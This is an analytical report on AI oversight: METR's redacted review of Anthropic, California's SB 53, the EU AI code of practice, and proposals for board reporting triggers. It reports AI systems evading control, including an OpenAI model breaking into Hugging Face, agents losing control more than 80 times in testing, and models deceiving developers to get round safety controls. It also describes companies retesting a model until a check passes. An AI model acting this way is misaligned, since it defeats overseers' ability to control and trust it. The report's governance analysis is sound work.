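This reason is plausible because, if rapid AI research is dangerous, a report explaining how one company sped up its research could increase the danger. But the same details would also help Anthropic's competitors, so the company would want to keep them secret even if it didn't care about safety. Readers can't tell how much each motive contributed. METR had seen the material and could have judged the company's reason, but Brinsa notes that METR recorded it without endorsing it.

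In return, METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Without this right, readers would have seen a benchmark analysis with wide error bars and might reasonably have assumed that METR had nothing stronger. They now know that stronger evidence exists, but they have to trust METR's reading of it "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

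Readers who can't see the redacted evidence have to take a good deal on trust, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine them. An outside statistician with the same data might have reached a different figure, as other members of METR's team apparently did.

In an earlier review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report and had access only to the company's internal version of it. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review or removed any part, but it removed nothing. These terms were stricter than the later review's but led to fewer redactions, because the reviewers had seen less that the company wanted to protect. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness,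 since a company can avoid them entirely by showing a reviewer nothing sensitive.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could read the private version of the August report, so it could check how Anthropic had summarised its own evidence. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under a factor of two, and it thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

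METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that pace, a company makes as much progress in one year as it previously made in 1.97 years, about 11 days short of a doubling. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was a defensible summary of the company's best guess, but not a good summary of its uncertainty. A reader could not tell whether the estimate was 1.2 or 1.97, or that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gains by choosing a test that does not fully distinguish two kinds of defendant. A company can gain in a similar way, deliberately or not, by rounding a number in the direction that suits it.

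The difference mattered because a doubling was also the threshold at which Anthropic's safety policy calls for stronger precautions. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

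METR's complaint was about wording and emphasis, not a hidden disaster, but only someone with the private version could have made it. The AstraZeneca trial's monitoring board was in a similar position when it objected to the company's 79% figure. AstraZeneca published newer figures within days, whereas readers of METR's review still cannot see most of the data behind the disagreement.

### The statement of 10 November

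Anthropic's policy gives two ways to reach this threshold. The first is for a model to be able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic does not think is close. The second is for the company to "observe or expect" as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend looks likely to produce still more acceleration.

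The company's public position changed quickly in the weeks before its listing:

- On 26 October, in its first filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 5 November METR published its assessment and its review.
- On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.
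- On 10 November it told investors that it had met the threshold.

The last two statements are compatible because Anthropic based the second on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its observations of current models.

The dates don't establish that METR forced Anthropic to warn that the threshold might be imminent, because Anthropic gave the warning three days before METR published. But METR had finished its work inside the company by then, and Anthropic must have read the assessment before publication to redact it. Anthropic also made the statement in a securities filing, and a company about to sell shares has strong legal reasons not to mislead investors. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic may simply have updated its own forecasts. METR's assessment, securities law and new forecasts could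 all have contributed, but nothing published so far shows how much each did.

Allowing a forecast to trigger the threshold is sensible because benchmark scores lag behind research, and a company that waited for them to show a doubling would take precautions months too late. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it had redacted its own forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read the published assessment and the policy and thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, even without a forecast.

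Having met it, Anthropic plans to record critical development activity and use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by both people and AI systems. It also plans to do more security research and test more systematically whether its models behave as intended. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. METR may judge whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

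### Choosing who gets in

A company that grants access voluntarily can also refuse it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. The decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. A company may have good reasons for declining a test, such as a tight schedule or a dispute over security, but the institute could not require Anthropic to submit the model, whatever its reason.

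Five weeks later, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to that of employees. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six people would get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. The company could not veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are generous, but they do not replace the British test, because METR's autumn assessment relied on records and interviews, while the institute tests models directly.

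The two decisions together resemble a drug company's choice between research ethics boards. There is little sign that Anthropic wanted a lenient reviewer, because METR had already shown that it was not one. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the company's case. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one, and it criticised the survey's size and framing. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report. Anthropic then invited METR back and showed it far more information.

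Even so, a reviewer who needs another invitation has a reason to be careful. METR accepts no payment from Anthropic, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it cannot do this work without access. The pressure can affect someone who cares only about informing the public. Suppose that a frank report gives the public 10 units of useful information and a softened one gives 7. The company invites the reviewer back 90% of the time after a softened report and 80% of the time after a frank one. Then:

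- a reviewer who always softens can expect 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 reports, worth 10 × 7 = 70;
- a reviewer who is always frank can expect 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 reports, worth 5 × 10 = 50.

The reviewer does better here by softening its report, unless a frank one would leave its chance of being invited back above about 86%. A small risk of exclusion is therefore enough to make softening worthwhile, without the company having to threaten anyone. If the reviewer had a right to return whatever it wrote, frankness would be the better choice, by 100 to 70.

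METR's record suggests that it does not reason this way, or that it expects Anthropic to tolerate criticism. Anthropic also benefits from having a credible critic, which gives it a reason to keep inviting one. But the pressure may have effects that readers can't see, such as a request that the reviewer decides not to make. It will probably be stronger when a finding could delay a profitable model than when it concerns the difference between 1.97 and 2.

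A reviewer with access on these terms can correct a company's summary of its own evidence and tell the public that something important is missing, but can't make the company hand over a document or act on the findings. The trustees could help make the company act, since they can replace directors and have no shares to protect. They are also well placed to read the evidence that Anthropic removed, because showing it to four people in confidence would not help a rival laboratory. Anthropic's split between power and information is less serious than it looks from outside if the trustees have read METR's full findings. If they have read only the published version, they know little more about the acceleration than the public does.

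## Rules and proposals that fix what an AI overseer must be told

METR could correct Anthropic's summary of its own evidence because Anthropic had given it access. Anthropic turned down Britain's AI Security Institute, which therefore had no chance to do the same. Reporting rules are meant to take that choice away from companies. Under Delaware law, directors are already expected to have some system for hearing about serious risks, but they decide what the reports contain. California and the European Union now go further for AI developers, and both have recently tried to make OpenAI hand over information it had not volunteered.

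### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue of at least $500 million. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), companies must report certain safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

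The developer's incident report goes to the Office of Emergency Services and can be very brief. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. The developer doesn't have to attach logs or test results. Members of the public can also report incidents, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to do so.

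Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These are due every three months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, though the Act lets a developer set another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The duty covers models a developer never plans to release, like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident.

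SB 53 requires only one kind of report to go to a company's directors. Large developers must run an anonymous channel for employees who work on catastrophic risks, give anyone who uses it monthly updates, and share the warnings and the company's responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not share a warning with an officer or director accused in it. Before the Hugging Face incident, two OpenAI employees emailed executives to complain about weak monitoring. If they had used such a channel, the directors should have seen the complaint within about three months.

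The incident did not have to be reported. California said it fell below SB 53's threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under the Act, losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get round safety controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. These definitions leave out most near misses, which an overseer could learn from before anybody gets hurt.

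OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law by making companies monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. It may have wanted to make its competitors safer or to raise their costs. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a chief executive who doubted that smaller companies could absorb the expense as easily.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act applies to companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter covers the most capable models.

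A company that signs this chapter must give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including its risk assessment and test results, by the time the model goes on sale. It must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The company still chooses the evaluators, so it could satisfy the rule with lenient ones.

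The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the type of harm. A company has 2 days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face break-in seems to fit the 5-day category, although it injured nobody.

According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code also requires companies to assign four jobs: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the process works. The people doing these jobs must get staff, money, computing power and access to information. Oversight can go to a board committee, such as an audit committee, and assurance can go to the head of internal audit. These assignments at least identify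 who should have asked for information, but the code doesn't list documents that those people must receive on particular dates.

| Report | Recipient | Deadline | Who can demand more | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 incident | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is at risk | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| SB 53 internal-use risk summary | The same office | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
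| SB 53 employee warnings | Officers and directors | At least quarterly | Directors | Employees can sue over retaliation |
| EU incident | AI Office | 2 to 15 days | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU model report | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The penalties differ greatly in size. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, a 3% penalty is $600 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for one unreported incident is $1 million, which the same company takes in roughly every 26 minutes, so it is unlikely to worry the company much.

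### What happened when regulators asked

The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to the European market and impose fines, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

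In October the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, reports that the requests concerned the incidents in which the companies' models entered other organisations' systems, and that the AI Office sent them because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, probably because it largely exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. The accounts published so far mention no fine.

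California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met more open resistance. He served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026) and sued the company on 16 November. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). It also alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

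OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations, and dealt constructively with Bonta's office. It also complained that California was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has. No court has tested the allegations, and the claims Smalley describes are for unfair competition and public nuisance, not for breaking SB 53's reporting duties.

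The dispute supports both main explanations of weak oversight. The figure of 80 incidents seems to have come out because someone with legal powers asked for it, after months when the public had learned of such incidents one at a time. But a company willing to go to court can delay the details for a long time, which may be too slow for a regulator worried about the next model. In this case, seven weeks passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit.

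### A failed test on day 1

Neither law does much to inform a company's own board before a release. Suppose a model fails a safety test on day 1 and the company plans to release it on day 30. The first column below shows what might happen if managers decide what the board's safety committee hears. The second shows what might happen if a fixed rule sends every failure of a listed test to the committee's chair within 48 hours. The dates are invented.

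| Day | Managers choose what to report | A fixed trigger applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model fails | The model fails |
| 3 | Testers check whether the test was faulty | The chair receives the result and the test logs |
| 10 | Managers approve a fix | An outside evaluator is repeating the test |
| 20 | The altered model passes | The company is fixing the confirmed problem |
| 27 | The committee reads that an early issue "has been resolved" | The committee sees the repeat test and the fix |
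| 30 | Release | Release, if the committee is satisfied |

The managers in the first column have not lied, and they may be right that the fix works, but the committee has only three days to check. If an independent check takes 10 days, and a proper fix with retesting another 14, the committee needs 24 days. If it starts on day 3, it finishes on day 27 and the launch goes ahead on time. If it starts on day 27, it finishes on day 51, three weeks late. At $5 million for each day of delay, the same request costs the company nothing on day 3 and $105 million on day 27. Members who would insist on a free check may well give up an expensive one, so late information weakens their veto even though the veto rule stays the same.

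The trigger also stops a company from repeating a test until it gets the result it wants. Suppose a dangerous model has a 70% chance of failing each time. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%, so a committee that sees only the last result will usually see a pass.

SB 53 and the European code would not have helped this committee much. A failed test is not normally an incident under either. The European model report is due on day 30 and goes to a regulator. If an employee used SB 53's anonymous channel on day 1, and the company passed on warnings exactly once a quarter, the directors would have about a 32% chance (29/91) of hearing before day 30.

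A trigger also has weaknesses. If managers write the list of tests and the pass marks, they keep the advantage of the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, who designs the investigation to make a conviction more likely. Engineers could also run the test unofficially first and submit the model for the official run only once they know it will pass. To prevent this, the rule would have to cover every run, and someone outside the product team would have to check compliance.

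### Who would send the result

In clinical trials, an independent statistician does a similar job. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024), by the AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett, proposes that AI companies set up an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. The team would check whether the company's risk management works, give directors more accurate information about the risks, and take reports from whistleblowers. If a manager refused to give the auditors a document, the auditors could tell the directors, who can dismiss the manager.

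An internal auditor at WorldCom did roughly this, and it worked within weeks. Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. The last problem is especially serious in AI, because the people who best understand a new safety test are often the ones who designed it. An auditor with no knowledge of machine learning could still do the narrower job of checking that the result of day 1 reached the committee on day 3.

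Schuett, Anka Reuel and Alexis Carlier considered a separate body in *How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (2023). They divide the design into five choices: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind the company, and its resources. They offer options rather than a single blueprint, which is sensible because companies are organised so differently. But a company could therefore follow the paper and still build something like Axon's board, with good members and no protection against a 48-hour notice. The board's contract or statutes would have to include deadlines for reporting, a right to documents and a penalty for refusing them.

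Outside evaluators have tried to set their terms collectively. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions its staff's contribution to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of third-party evaluations. The standard is voluntary, so if a company rejects an evaluator's demands, the evaluator can only withdraw or publish a report that admits the shortfall. A shared standard could still strengthen evaluators' bargaining position. A company can replace a single evaluator that insists on seeing raw results, but if every respected evaluator insists on the same minimum, the company has to accept it or go without a respected evaluation. This works only if few evaluators accept less to win a valuable contract.

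### A standards body founded by the companies it would judge

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning an AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are undecided, so it isn't yet clear what would happen to a member that refused to report.

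Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body under federal oversight. According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, the White House drafted an order but backed off after the heads of Meta and Nvidia objected, and told the three companies to agree among themselves first. A working group is now discussing the body's functions and leaders. Possible scientific advisers include METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who is joining OpenAI's safety committee, although the group had not approached everyone on its list.

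For now, the founders set the agenda by choosing who will run the body and which questions it will handle. The body would decide which models are advanced enough to need evaluation. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face evaluation at first. Some people in the industry fear that the standards will become a barrier to competitors. Others would like the body to run its own tests, because the government's centre is short of resources.

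The model is FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. FINRA shows that an industry body can have the power to enforce its rules, but most of that power comes from the state. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and the SEC reviews FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. Without compulsory membership, an AI company that disliked a ruling could leave. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July that design choices would decide whether a FINRA-style body for AI worked. The founders have since given up one of those choices, government oversight.

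A separate White House accord in September committed companies to working with an independent auditor or evaluator. President Trump called it "morally binding" (quoted in Koch, 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*), so companies that refuse appear to face no legal penalty.

### Objections to compulsory reports

Companies worry most about keeping sensitive details secret. A detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment could help an attacker, and Anthropic made a similar argument when it redacted METR's findings. SB 53 partly addresses this concern by exempting incident reports from California's public records law, but the state can still pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so there is a case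 for sending regulators a summary and letting them inspect the sensitive details at the company. Secrecy is a weak reason to withhold those details from a company's own directors, who already owe it confidentiality.

Confidential reports do not inform the public, however. California's emergency office must start publishing anonymised annual reports by January 2027, according to a summary of the bill by the law firm Fisher Phillips. There are so few large developers that readers may guess which company is meant, and the office might remove the useful parts to prevent this.

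Overload is also a danger. The ethics board that received 200 reports of harm a month learned little from them. Suppose a company finishes 12 models a year and runs 1,000 automated safety tests on each, and 2% of the tests raise false alarms. A trigger on every test would send the committee 240 false alarms a year, while a trigger on only the 20 most important would send about five. The short list will miss some real problems, which is a reason to have internal auditors read the other results and to let the committee see any result it asks for.

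Staff may also write less down when they know that a regulator or a hostile lawyer will read it. California's SB 53 could encourage this because it requires summaries of "any assessment" of internal risk, so a company can report less by assessing less. The dismissals at OpenAI in October probably made its employees more reluctant to speak. Replacing written opinions with required tests and automatic logs would help, since an engineer can't leave an awkward result out of those logs.

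The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if pilots promptly report their mistakes to a system run by NASA. Employees of AI companies could have similar protection for early reports. Some careless people would escape punishment, which seems acceptable for near misses but much less so for serious harm.

The hardest objection to answer is that the people who receive the reports might not act on them. Enron's directors, for example, received the list of LJM deals every year. Erpenbach's *Board Oversight of AI* warns that an update can change what a system does while its approval and tidy paperwork stay in place, and recommends treating material updates as events that may reopen the approval. That would at least give the committee a current decision to make.

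A rule can also specify what happens if the committee does nothing. In the example above, a failed test could block the release until the committee records a decision in writing. Under most present arrangements, the launch proceeds if the committee doesn't respond. The rule would give managers a reason to make sure that the committee had read the report, and members could no longer say that they hadn't noticed it. American drug trials use the opposite default. A company may normally begin a trial 30 days after applying unless the FDA objects, but the FDA has full-time staff to read the applications.

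California may attach stronger consequences to reports. Recommendations that Governor Gavin Newsom released on 18 November would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout development and let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026). They are not yet law, but *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has said he will work with the legislature on them from January. Officials may hesitate to order a shutdown over an ambiguous test result because the step is so drastic. An automatic hold of a week or two on a single release would be easier to use.
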